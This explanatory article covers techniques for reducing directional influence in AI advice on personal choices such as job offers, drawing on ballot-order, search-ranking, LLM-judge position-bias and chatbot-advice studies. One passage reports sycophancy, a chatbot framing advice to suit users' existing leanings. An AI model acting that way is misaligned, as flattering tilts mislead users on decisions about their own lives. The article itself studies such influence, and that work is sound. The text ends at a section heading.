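# Design techniques for reducing directional influence in AI advice on personal decisions

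## What directional influence is and how four techniques try to reduce it

People ask AI assistants, which are chat programs built on large language models (LLMs), whether to take a job, leave a partner or have an operation. An assistant can influence these choices without recommending anything, through the order in which it lists the options, the words it uses to describe the facts, the questions it asks and the reasons it mentions. This influence is directional when it moves people, on average, towards one option or one set of values. Four design techniques aim to reduce it: randomising or counterbalancing the order of options, framing the same facts in several ways, asking open questions, and making reasons explicit. All four are older than chatbots, and pollsters, doctors and counsellors have long experience with them.

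The subject matters mostly because of scale. A friend who favors adventure sways a handful of people, and their other friends lean other ways. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect choices with real stakes. If a widely used model presents job offers with a slight lean, everyone who asks it about one gets the same lean.

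### A job offer in another city

In an invented case, a user who earns 50,000 a year has a job offer of 65,000 in another city, but their partner wants to stay where they are. The user asks an assistant whether to accept. Each of the four replies below differs from its counterpart in only one feature. None of them recommends anything, and all the facts in them are true.

| Feature | One version of the reply | Its counterpart |
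| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of options | "You could accept, ask to work remotely, or decline." | "You could decline, ask to work remotely, or accept." |
| Framing | "If you decline, you give up 15,000 a year." | "If you accept, you gain 15,000 a year." |
| Questions | "Would you regret turning this down in five years?" | "Would you regret it if the move strained your relationship?" |
| Stated reasons | Pay, career prospects and a change of scene, then the partner's wish | The partner's wish, nearby friends and the cost of moving, then the pay |

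The wordings in the middle column probably favour the move a little more than those on the right, but this is a guess that needs testing.

### Decisions with no outside standard

A personal decision is a choice about one's own life whose right answer depends largely on what the chooser values. Many medical choices are personal decisions. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, an article in the BMJ, argues that an accurate medical diagnosis is no longer enough to determine the proper treatment, because doctors also need an accurate "preference diagnosis", an understanding of how the patient weighs the benefits against the risks and side effects. Two patients with the same disease, or two people with the same job offer, can rightly choose differently.

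This makes influence hard to judge. A researcher could check whether an assistant's advice on the boiling point of water moved people towards the right answer, but could not do the same for advice on the job offer. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, the philosopher Villiger (2026) describes two kinds of choice that lack such a check. In a hard choice, such as whether to become a physician or a philosopher, the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they differ too much in kind to settle the choice by tossing a coin. The existing reasons do not decide it, so the person has to commit to one option by making some feature of it their own reason. In a transformative choice, such as whether to have a child, people cannot know beforehand what the outcome will be like for them, and living through it may change what they value.

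Moving cities for a job could be a hard choice or a transformative one. If it is hard, a small push can have a large effect, since nothing else settles the matter. If it is transformative, asking people a year later whether they are happy is only a partial check, because their values may have changed since they chose.

A researcher also cannot simply compare the choice with what the person "really" wanted. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) examines choices that vary with arbitrary features of presentation. It shows that, under plausible assumptions, researchers can recover the preferences of people who choose the same thing however the options are presented. To recover the preferences of a whole population, they also need to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to presentation. When a user accepts the job under one wording and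 declines it under the other, neither choice is obviously the true preference.

### Influence and information

Many of a reply's effects are welcome. Suppose the assistant mentions that rents in the new city are twice as high, and the user declines for that reason. The fact is true and relevant, and the user would readily cite it to a friend. The user would not cite the fact that "decline" came first in the list. Reordering the options adds no facts, so if the order alone changes the user's choice, that is influence without information.

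Opinion polls show both. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in 2005, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". The two questions described the same policy in different words. In January 2003, 68% favoured military action in Iraq, but 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The longer question included a possible consequence that a sensible person would want to weigh.

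Still, the pollster picked that consideration and left out others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the same worry about measures that only inform. Nutrition labels are accurate, but their presence may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste. The fourth row of the table has this problem. Each reason is true, but giving three for one side and one for the other favors the first side. No assistant can mention everything, so information and influence are hardest to tell apart in the choice of what to include.

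The order of options can also convey information. Readers may reasonably assume that an adviser lists the most promising option first, which is misleading if the assistant didn't rank the options that way. Some lists also have a natural order. Pew Research Center generally does not shuffle scales that run from "excellent" to "poor", because the sequence helps people answer, though it may reverse the scale for some respondents.

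Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, argue that a designer who knows enough cannot avoid influencing people by leaving the reply alone. Their example is a cafeteria manager who can predict what customers will tend to pick under every layout, including the one she inherited. She has to have some layout, so leaving the food where it stands is also a choice with foreseeable effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the inevitability of some influence does not justify every kind. Passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door. This is compatible with the view of Ivanković and Moles, who say that the direction in which a layout pushes still needs defending. For a personal decision, it is difficult to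 defend any direction at all, which is why techniques that might favour none are of interest.

### The four techniques

Randomising lets chance decide the order each person sees, so one user may read about accepting first and the next about declining. Counterbalancing makes every order appear equally often, either across users or within one reply that goes through the options forwards and then backwards. Both techniques address the influence of an option's position. Pew Research Center randomises many of its answer lists because people tend to choose late items when they hear a list on the telephone and early items when they read it themselves. Pew acknowledges that randomising leaves these order effects in place and spreads the bias randomly. Ivanković and Moles report an argument for randomising, that nobody is steering anybody under a random layout, but they add that a designer who truly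 leaves the layout to chance gives up the power to veto a bad one. In the job example, chance might put the warning that the offer expires tomorrow where the user is likely to miss it.

Presenting several framings is meant to reduce the influence of how a choice is described. A framing is one of several accurate descriptions of the same facts. A reply that uses this technique would tell the user both that accepting gains 15,000 a year and that declining gives it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that patients more readily choose an operation when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same operation is described as having a 10% fatality rate. A doctor can give both figures but has to give one first, so the technique reintroduces a small influence from order.

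Open questions, such as "What matters most to you here?", are meant to reduce influence by not suggesting an answer. Both questions about regret in the table are leading questions because they suggest one. Even a list of possible answers can influence what people say. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which single issue had mattered most to them. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy and 8% named something that was not on the list. When voters answered in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% named something other than the five issues. An assistant that asks open questions leaves the user to raise the considerations, which is more work for the user.

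Making reasons explicit draws attention to considerations that would otherwise influence the user unnoticed. The assistant sets out the arguments for each option and why they might count, or it asks the user to write down their own. Ivanković and Moles discuss a claim by the legal scholar Mitchell that asking people for the reasons behind a choice can weaken the effect of gain and loss framings. They accept the evidence but doubt that it applies widely, because people's attention is limited. For example, a student who heeds the cafeteria's posters for a few days stops noticing them once exams begin. That objection is weaker for a job offer, which comes up rarely and gets more thought than a choice of meal. A more serious problem follows from Villiger's account of hard choices. He allows that a person may find a reason in text from an AI system, endorse it and so make it their own. But the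 more reasons an assistant spells out, the more it supplies the reasons people use to commit to an option, so they may all choose reflectively and still draw on the same list.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose that 100 users get the reply that lists "accept" first. 12 move towards the job and 2 towards staying, compared with what they would have done without a reply. So the reply moves 14 people, and the net shift is 10 towards the job. The developer then applies one of the techniques, which can have broadly three outcomes.

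1. Fewer people are moved. The counts drop to, say, 3 and 2. This is a reduction of influence in the plain sense.
2. As many people are moved, but in differing directions: 7 towards the job and 7 towards staying. The net shift is zero while 14 people still choose differently because of the reply. This is spread influence.
3. The push survives in another feature of the reply. The order is now random, but every version still asks about regret at turning the job down, and the counts stay near 12 and 2. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, open with almost the same dilemma and remark that "apparent balance can conceal unequal emphasis".

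Real cases can mix these. A technique might halve the number of people moved and scatter the rest.

Someone who fears that one company's model will tilt millions of people's decisions the same way has reason to welcome spread influence, because it removes the common tilt. Someone concerned about the individual user has much less reason to welcome it, because fourteen people still chose where to live partly because of the order of a list, even though that order was random.

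A reply that says everything twice, or answers only with questions, may also give users less of the help they came for. Judging a technique therefore requires knowing how many people the reply still influences, whether it moves them in the same direction, and how much help they lose.

### How an experiment detects influence

Researchers can't watch the same user decide both with and without a reply, so they compare groups. They randomly assign people to different versions of the reply. As Pew Research Center explains, this means the version a person sees does not depend on their earlier answers or any other personal characteristic. With large enough groups, a difference in what the groups choose comes from the version rather than from differences between the people in them.

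Comparing the "accept first" reply with the "decline first" reply isolates the effect of order. To learn whether the reply as a whole changed anyone's decision, researchers need a control group that gets no advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. Participants rated the chatbot more convincing than the human adviser, yet donations did not differ between the groups. Asking people how persuasive they find an adviser is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its influence on their decisions.

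When the outcome is a score, such as a rating from 0 to 10 of how inclined someone is to move, researchers often report the average shift as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the average shifts by one point and the standard deviation is two, d is 0.5.

A treatment can change many people's outcomes even when its average effect is zero. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes 20 relatives who might each receive a heart transplant. Ten would die with the transplant and ten without it, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant changes the outcome for 12 of them, killing 6 who would have lived and saving 6 who would have died. For AI advice, let *p* be the share of people whom a reply moves towards the job and *q* the share whom it moves away. The experiment measures *p* − *q*. It does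 not measure the total share of people moved, *p* + *q*, because each person shows only one of their two possible choices.

The data do set limits on how many people the difference between the replies moved. If 55% accept the job in one group and 45% in the other, it moved at least 10% of people and possibly all of them. If exactly half accept in both groups, it could have moved anywhere from nobody to everybody, so spread influence is easily mistaken for no influence.

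Researchers can narrow the range by recording which way people lean beforehand. They need to do the same in the control group, since people also change their minds on their own. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used initial leanings to look for an effect of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view the user has already shown. If the chatbot reinforced everyone's initial leaning, people who leaned opposite ways would move further apart, and the overall average might not change. The chatbot did frame its advice to suit people's leanings, but on average the chats brought their choices closer together.

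Another approach is to show the same person both versions and count how often their choice changes. This comes closest to observing individual shifts directly, but people remember their first answer and may stick to it to be consistent, which would make the count too low.

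## Randomising the order of options on ballots, in search results and in AI comparisons

Randomising the order of two options splits the advantage of coming first evenly between them on average, but it doesn't stop the order from influencing individual choices. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 choose option A in any order, 35 choose option B in any order, and 20 choose whichever comes first. If A always comes first, 65 people choose it, compared with 45 if B always comes first. If a coin toss sets the order separately for each person, 55 people choose A on average, because about half of the 20 see A first.

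The coin toss removes the push towards one option that either fixed order would give. The same 20 people still take the first option they see, so the order still influences them, but that influence is now spread across both options.

With 10,000 users in the same proportions, 2,000 follow the order. The number of them who choose A behaves like the number of heads in 2,000 coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of √(2,000 × ½ × ½), or about 22. The total for A will therefore fall within 45 of 5,500 about 95% of the time. A developer can predict the total to within half a percentage point, but can only guess what any one of those 2,000 people will choose. Exact counterbalancing, where 5,000 users see each order, reduces the standard deviation only to 20, because the number of the 2,000 who see each order is still random.

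The 55 matches the number who would choose A without any order effect only if the 20 would split evenly after thinking it over. If 16 of them would settle on A, the uninfluenced figure is 61, and if only 4 would, it is 49. The two fixed orders show only that it lies between 45 and 65. Goldin and Reck's result implies that the 80 consistent people are a guide to the other 20 only if the two groups have similar preferences. If the choice is a hard one in Villiger's sense, the 20 may have no settled preference.

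The same problem occurs in real polls. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a September 1997 Gallup poll in which half the respondents rated Bill Clinton's honesty before Al Gore's, and the other half rated Gore first. Clinton got 50% when he was rated first and 57% when he was rated second. Gore got 68% when rated first and 60% when rated second. Averaging the two orders gives Clinton 53.5%, which is a fair summary of the poll but not obviously a truer measure of what people thought of him than 50% or 57%.

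With three or more options, random order also influences choices. Suppose there is a third option, C, that nobody would pick on its merits. Nobody picks C if it always comes last, but in random order it comes first a third of the time and gets about 7 of the 20 people who pick whichever option comes first. Random order gives every option the same share of these people, which helps unpopular options most.

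### California's alphabet lottery

Until 1975, California listed incumbents first in most statewide races. The state's Supreme Court struck down both that rule and alphabetical order, and the legislature replaced them with a lottery. Before each election, officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random, and the resulting order determines how names are listed in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each district after that, the top name moves to the bottom, so every candidate for a statewide office comes first in roughly the same number of districts.

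Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used the lottery to measure how being listed first affects a candidate's vote share. For each of 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002, they compared the vote share in districts where the candidate was listed first with the share in all other districts. The table gives the average gain from being listed first in percentage points, with a 95% margin of error.

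| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic | 0.1 ± 0.9 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Republican | −0.1 ± 1.0 | 2.2 ± 0.9 |
| Green | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 3.2 ± 2.3 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 6.6 ± 2.8 |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |

In general elections, being listed first gave Democrats and Republicans no measurable advantage. Minor parties gained a few tenths of a point, which is large relative to their share of the vote. Four of the seven presidential candidates on the ballot in 2000 got less than half a percent of California's vote. In primaries, being listed first helped candidates of every party. Ho and Imai estimate that in 7 of 59 primaries, the runner-up's gain from being listed first might have exceeded the winner's margin, although they give the number as four in the caption to their chart.

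One explanation for the effect of ballot order is that reading about each further candidate takes effort, and voters stop when the next name no longer seems worth it. A party label saves voters that effort, except in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. Someone with a job offer knows the options far better than most voters know the candidates for state controller, so order should matter less. But if the choice is hard, there is no equivalent of a party label to settle it, so order could still have an influence.

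A gain of two points means that at least 2 in every 100 primary voters chose differently because of a name's position on the ballot. Rotation doesn't reduce that number, because voters still favour the name at the top of their list. But the top name differs between districts, so the gains partly offset each other statewide. Rotation doesn't deprive voters of help, because ballot order was never meant as advice.

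How often the order is randomised matters, because a single draw can leave it correlated with other factors. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy had earlier reported that George W. Bush did about 9.5 points better in California in 2000 where his name came first than where it came last. Ho and Imai attributed the gap to geography. A single draw determines the order in each of the 80 districts, the state numbers the districts from north to south, and Bush's name happened to come first in districts with more registered Republicans. When they compared first place with every other place, the gain shrank to about one point and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

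*Election by Lottery* (Miller, 2010) points out that California's local elections draw a random order of candidates but don't rotate it, so every voter in a local race sees the same name at the top. This is fair to candidates over many elections, since no surname always comes first, but within any one election a single candidate gets all the advantage of being listed first. An AI assistant whose developer drew a random order once, before release, would resemble these local ballots. To vary which option gets the advantage from user to user, the assistant needs to draw a new order for each conversation.

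Being listed first also helps some candidates more than others. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) analysed 29,076 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021. The top spot on the ballot added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share and about 5 points to the chance of winning. Among non-incumbents, non-white candidates gained 1.9 points of vote share and white candidates 1.2. In the least Democratic counties, the gains were about 3 points and 1 point respectively. Freeder and colleagues argue that being listed first draws attention, which most helps candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook.

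Giving each option an equal chance of coming first therefore doesn't benefit them all equally. In the job example, any user will think of accepting or declining, but may not think of asking to work remotely. If order affects options in a reply as it affects candidates on a ballot, the remote option would gain more from being listed first than the other two, and a random order would leave a small net push towards it. That push may be welcome, since the user learns of a possibility they had missed.

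### Alternating search results and warning readers

Users expect a search engine to put the best results at the top, so its ranking is supposed to help them, unlike the order of names on a ballot. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when the ranking favours one side and whether anything can counteract the effect. They recruited 3,600 people online, most of them in the United States, and asked them to choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for UK prime minister in 2015. Participants read short neutral biographies and said whom they would vote for, then spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine and chose again.

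Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages, half favouring Cameron and half favouring Miliband. A third of the participants saw the pro-Cameron pages first, a third saw the pro-Miliband pages first, and the rest saw the two kinds alternate. The warnings also varied. One group of 1,200 saw none, a second saw a banner stating whether the ranking favoured a candidate, and a third saw the banner plus a mark beside each result showing whom it favoured.

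Without a warning, the number of people who would vote for the candidate at the top of their results rose by 39.0%, from roughly 390 to 545 of the 800 people shown one-sided rankings. A warning banner cut the rise to 22.1%, and the banner with marks cut it to 13.8%. Epstein and colleagues conclude that only alternating the results eliminated the effect.

That conclusion is about the average. The paper's appendix also counts how many people changed their vote in each direction, and adding up those counts gives detail that the average leaves out. In the bottom row, where the ranking favoured nobody, "towards" means towards Miliband.

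| Ranking and warning | People | Changed towards | Changed away | All who changed | Net shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided, no warning | 800 | 182 | 29 | 26% | 19 points |
| One-sided, banner | 800 | 120 | 32 | 19% | 11 points |
| One-sided, banner and marks | 800 | 102 | 50 | 19% | 6.5 points |
| Alternating, no warning | 400 | 52 | 39 | 23% | 3 points |

Alternating the order seems to have removed the net shift in one direction, but almost as many people still changed their vote. The net shift fell from 19 points to 3, and with groups of this size the remaining 3 could be chance. The share of people who changed their vote fell from 26% to 23%, and that drop could be chance too.

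This doesn't prove that the order of the pages moved 23% of people. Nobody in the experiment answered twice without searching in between, so it's unclear how many would have changed their answer anyway. Others presumably read something they thought important, which is what searching is for. The experiment can't separate these people from any who were swayed by whichever page they opened first. It does show that the choice of ranking mattered, because the one-sided rankings changed the final vote of nearly one person in five, at a minimum, compared with the alternating version. It's still unclear whether alternation reduced the number of people influenced by order or only pushed them in different directions.

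The warnings had a clearer effect on the number of people who changed their vote. With one warning, it fell from 211 of 800 to 152, which is more than chance would readily explain. Adding the marks as a second warning left the number at 152, but fewer of those people moved towards the favoured candidate and more moved away, so the net shift fell further. Epstein and colleagues suggest that some participants were reacting against an attempt to sway them, in which case the warnings themselves influenced some votes.

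Noticing the bias without a warning didn't protect people from it. Among participants who saw no warning, 8.1% showed in their comments that they had noticed the bias, and votes for the favoured candidate rose more among them (67.9%) than among the rest (36.8%). The researchers speculate that these participants took a high ranking as a sign of merit. Users of an assistant may likewise assume that the first option in a reply is the best, which is a reason to tell them when the order is random.

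Alternating also differs from shuffling. If the search engine had shuffled the 30 pages separately for each person, the top three would all have favoured the same candidate for about 22% of people. The shuffle would balance out over thousands of users, but most of them would not get far enough down the list to see a balanced set. Epstein and colleagues cite a survey in which the first three results received 62% of all clicks. For the individual, balance within one page of results matters more than balance across users.

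Alternation also reduces usefulness because it puts balance ahead of relevance. If a user had ten good reasons to take a job and two to refuse it, a strictly alternating reply would have to leave out eight of the reasons to take it or invent weak ones for refusing. Alternation also requires someone to judge which side each page favours, and the researchers used four raters for this.

These effects are probably smaller in everyday life. Epstein and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound, because they used the most one-sided pages they could find and participants who mostly had no strong opinions about the candidates. People considering a job offer usually start with stronger opinions.

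### Order effects on the reader and on the model

The order of options can affect both the AI model, which processes them in the order the user typed them, and the user, who reads about one option before the other in the reply. Someone who asks "Should I take the job or stay?" may get a different assessment from someone who asks "Should I stay or take the job?" Shuffling the options in the finished reply does not correct this, because the assessment is already in the text. Even a model that is unaffected by the order of the question has to list one option first in its answer, which can affect the user.

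The findings on ballots and search results apply to people reading chatbot replies only by analogy. A reply typically discusses two or three options in connected prose, and the user has usually thought about them before asking. A direct test would randomly assign users to replies that discuss either accepting or declining first, then compare their decisions.

The test would need many users if the effect is small. Suppose about half of users accept the job. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, about the advantage of being listed first in a California primary, researchers would need nearly 10,000 users for each version. For a difference as large as the 19 points in the search experiment, they would need about 110 for each. An experiment with a few hundred participants could therefore miss a two-point effect, which would amount to 20,000 people among a million with job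 offers.

There is much more direct evidence about the models, because developers often use LLMs as judges. They show a model two answers to the same question and ask which is better. If the model's choice changes when the answers swap places, the order caused the change.

### Comparing the options in both orders

The usual remedy is to run the comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes doing this for each pair of answers, and *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking AI models, describes averaging the scores from the two passes. An assistant could do the same with the job offer before replying.

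1. Give the model the user's situation and priorities, with "accept" before "decline", and ask it to score how well each option suits this user.
2. Start a new conversation and repeat the request with "decline" before "accept".
3. Match the scores to the options rather than to their positions, and average them.
4. Check whether the same option came out ahead both times. If it didn't, tell the user that the comparison is too close to call.

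The model might give accepting a 7 and declining a 5 in the first run, then give accepting a 5 and declining a 6 when the order is reversed. Accepting has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. But the higher-scoring option changed with the order, so a careful assistant would report that disagreement rather than the half-point lead.

The second run needs a new conversation because a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed a model's answer to one yes/no question and measured the effect on its answer to another question about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?" The first answer shifted the second across 22 openly available models, although nothing in the conversation asked for consistency. A model that has just scored accepting above declining might therefore keep that ranking when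 the options are reversed, and the check would miss an order effect.

Any labels on the options need swapping too, because changing which label stood for which answer altered several results in Kang's pilot test of a small Qwen model. The model was almost certain of its answers on 17 of 18 pairs of questions in the main version of the test. Asking such a model again in the same order mostly returns the same answer, so repetition alone won't reveal the effect of the order.

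With more options, trying every order soon becomes impractical, because three options have 6 possible orders and five have 120. Rotating the options requires far fewer orders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied a related problem, the order in which a marking scheme lists the scores a judge may give. It used 2*n* rotations for *n* scores, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A five-point scale needs 10 orders instead of 120. The same method would work for five options in a personal decision, although the assistant would need ten times the computation and the user might wait longer.

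### How strongly order affects current models

The effect of answer order varies widely between models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. When the order was reversed, judgements were inconsistent for 25.3% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models on how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% when every pair appeared in both orders. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. Larger models and models that reason before answering generally had smaller gaps, but some still favoured one position. The paper had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all stay under 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did,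 at 3.8.

Order can affect most questions even when its average effect is small. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 29 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, the first answer won the majority of verdicts on 17 questions and did not on the other 12, a split that chance could explain. But when each question was analysed separately, position had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29. These effects ran in different directions and largely cancelled out. This is spread influence inside the model itself, and a small average, such as the 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, cannot rule it out.

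A developer also cannot correct for order by always marking down the first option, because the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a set of text summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order in 329 cases, and in 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in 794 of 908 such cases and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, with a milder tendency towards second place. The only safe assumption is that there may be an effect, which developers can detect by swapping the order of the options.

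None of these tests involved a personal decision, and choosing the better of two texts differs from weighing a job against a relationship. There is some reason to expect order to have more influence on advice about personal decisions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that position has the most influence when the two candidates are close in quality. If a model rates the options in a hard choice as similarly close, the order in which the user lists them could determine which one it favours.

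Swapping also has a drawback when the order effect is very strong. *OSCAR* reports that one judge picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgements when the same pairs appeared in both orders. If such a judge only names a winner, averaging its two verdicts gives a tie almost every time, which removes the bias but also nearly all the useful information. Scores that record how strongly the judge favours each answer may preserve more of this information. *OSCAR* examines whether such a judge is unable to tell good answers from bad ones or whether the position effect hides its ability to do so.

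### Preferences that survive the swap

Suppose a model's score for an option is the sum of three parts: how well the option fits the user (*f*), the model's general lean towards options of that kind (*m*), and a bonus for coming first (*b*). When accepting comes first, it scores *f*ₐ + *m*ₐ + *b*, and declining scores *f*ᵈ + *m*ᵈ. When declining comes first, it gets the bonus instead. Averaged over the two orders, the difference between accepting and declining is

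(*f*ₐ − *f*ᵈ) + (*m*ₐ − *m*ᵈ).

The bonus has dropped out, provided it is the same size for both options. The lean is still there in full.

For example, declining might fit this user slightly better, by 6 points to 5, while the model adds 3 points to accepting and 1 point to whichever option is listed first. With accepting first, the scores are 9 for accepting and 6 for declining. With declining first, they are 8 and 7. Accepting wins both times, so the check in step 4 finds no problem, and the averages of 8.5 and 6.5 make the result look reliable. The model adds the same 3 points to accepting for every user, however they phrase the question.

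An AI judge that favours long answers can pick the longer one in both orders and so appear consistent. Research on AI judges measures such preferences separately from the effect of order. *Reliability without Validity* reports each model's tendency to favour longer answers alongside its position bias. *OSCAR* has separate terms for position, length, and whether an answer came from the judge's own family of models.

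*DIAL* (2026), another method for correcting AI judges, first removes order effects and then, in a separate stage, matches human preferences using a limited number of comparisons made by people. Using other people's comparisons makes sense when the goal is to predict which answer people in general would prefer. For the job offer, though, what strangers would choose doesn't settle what suits this user. Only the user can correct the model's lean, and to do that they need to know it exists.

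## When the advice itself is random

Chance can decide which option an adviser recommends as well as which one comes first. In one experiment, people who were undecided about a choice such as quitting a job or leaving a partner flipped a virtual coin for advice. In another, people read ChatGPT's verdict on a moral dilemma, unaware that the chatbot had also given the opposite verdict. The direction of the advice was arbitrary in both experiments, but it still changed many people's actions or judgments.

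### A coin toss for undecided people

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) describes a website he opened in January 2013 for people struggling with a decision. He recruited them through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, Reddit, and articles in the Financial Times and Forbes. Visitors chose a question from a menu, estimated how likely they were to make the change, and watched a simulated coin toss. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. Over about a year the site produced 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

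At two months, about half of the people who got heads had made the change, compared with a quarter of those who got tails. The toss therefore determined the choice for roughly 25 in every 100 people. About half of those 25 would have done the same thing without it, which leaves about 13 in 100 who acted differently because of the coin. It influenced even people who had put their chance of making the change at 100%. About 80% of them made the change after heads, compared with less than half after tails.

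The coin had less effect on decisions that outside raters considered important. The table gives Levitt's estimates with 95% margins of error. The middle column shows how many more people made the change after heads than after tails, and the last column shows how much happier the change made those who followed the coin.

| Decision | Extra changes after heads, at two months (percentage points) | Gain in happiness from changing, at six months (points out of ten) |
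| --- | --- | --- |
| Less important decisions | 36 ± 2 | −0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Important decisions | 11 ± 2 | 2.2 ± 1.3 |
| Quitting a job | 6 ± 4 | 5.2 ± 4.5 |
| Breaking up | 17 ± 6 | 2.7 ± 2.5 |
| Moving | 0 ± 7 | 3.2 ± 5.4 |

Levitt calculated the effect on happiness indirectly, because people who make a change differ in many ways from people who don't. He compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, since only chance separated the two groups. For important decisions, his estimates imply that the heads group was about 0.24 points happier after six months, and the share who had made the change was 11.2 percentage points higher. If the extra changes caused the whole difference in happiness, each raised happiness by about 2.2 points (roughly 0.24 ÷ 0.112). Dividing by such a small share magnifies any other effect the coin had on happiness. If being told to make a change had raised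 people's happiness by 0.05 points, whether or not they acted on it, this would have added more than 0.4 points to the estimate.

The participants were also unusual. They were mostly young, male and highly educated, many were fans of Levitt's work, and all were willing to consult a coin about a personal decision. Levitt regards his estimates of how far people followed the coin as an upper bound. The estimates also depend on who answered the survey and whether they reported truthfully what they did. Some participants had named a friend or relative who could report on them separately, which gave Levitt a partial check. In the working-paper version, Levitt (2016) found that about 86% of those who had followed the coin, according to the friend or relative, returned the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who hadn't. That difference could produce a gap of three or four points between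 heads and tails even if the coin had no effect. The 17-point gap for breaking up is much larger than this, but the 6-point gap for quitting a job is only slightly larger.

### Opposite verdicts from ChatGPT

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

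A week later, 1,851 US residents each read one of these six answers and then judged a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the switch version, intervening means diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, it means pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Some participants learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, while others read that it came from a moral adviser. The two dilemmas, two named sources and six answers made 24 conditions.

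*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports that 63% of people approved of pushing the stranger in the bridge version of the trolley problem after reading a ChatGPT answer in favour of it, compared with 25% after reading one against it. When the same answers were attributed to a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. In a repeat of the bridge version with 1,269 people in May 2023, the figures for ChatGPT's advice were 70% and 27%. The advice also shifted judgements in the switch version.

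These gaps apply to attentive readers. In the first experiment, the researchers analysed only the 767 people who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was. If the advice had no effect on anyone else, the 38-point gap would shrink to about 16 points across all participants. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each verdict moved people from their own view.

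When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. This figure alone is weak evidence that participants underestimated the advice's influence. The 38-point gap means that the verdict determined the judgement of at least 38 people in 100. About half of them would have read the verdict they already favoured, so the advice may have changed the judgement of only 19 in 100, which is close to the 20% who said they would have judged differently. Participants' guesses about how they would have judged without advice are better evidence. If participants had known how the advice affected them, these guesses would have been the same whichever answer they had read. But the guesses of people who had read opposite answers still differed, and when the advice came from ChatGPT, they differed about as much as their actual judgements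 did.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice also influenced some kinds of decision other than moral dilemmas. The advice had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

### Newer models give steadier verdicts

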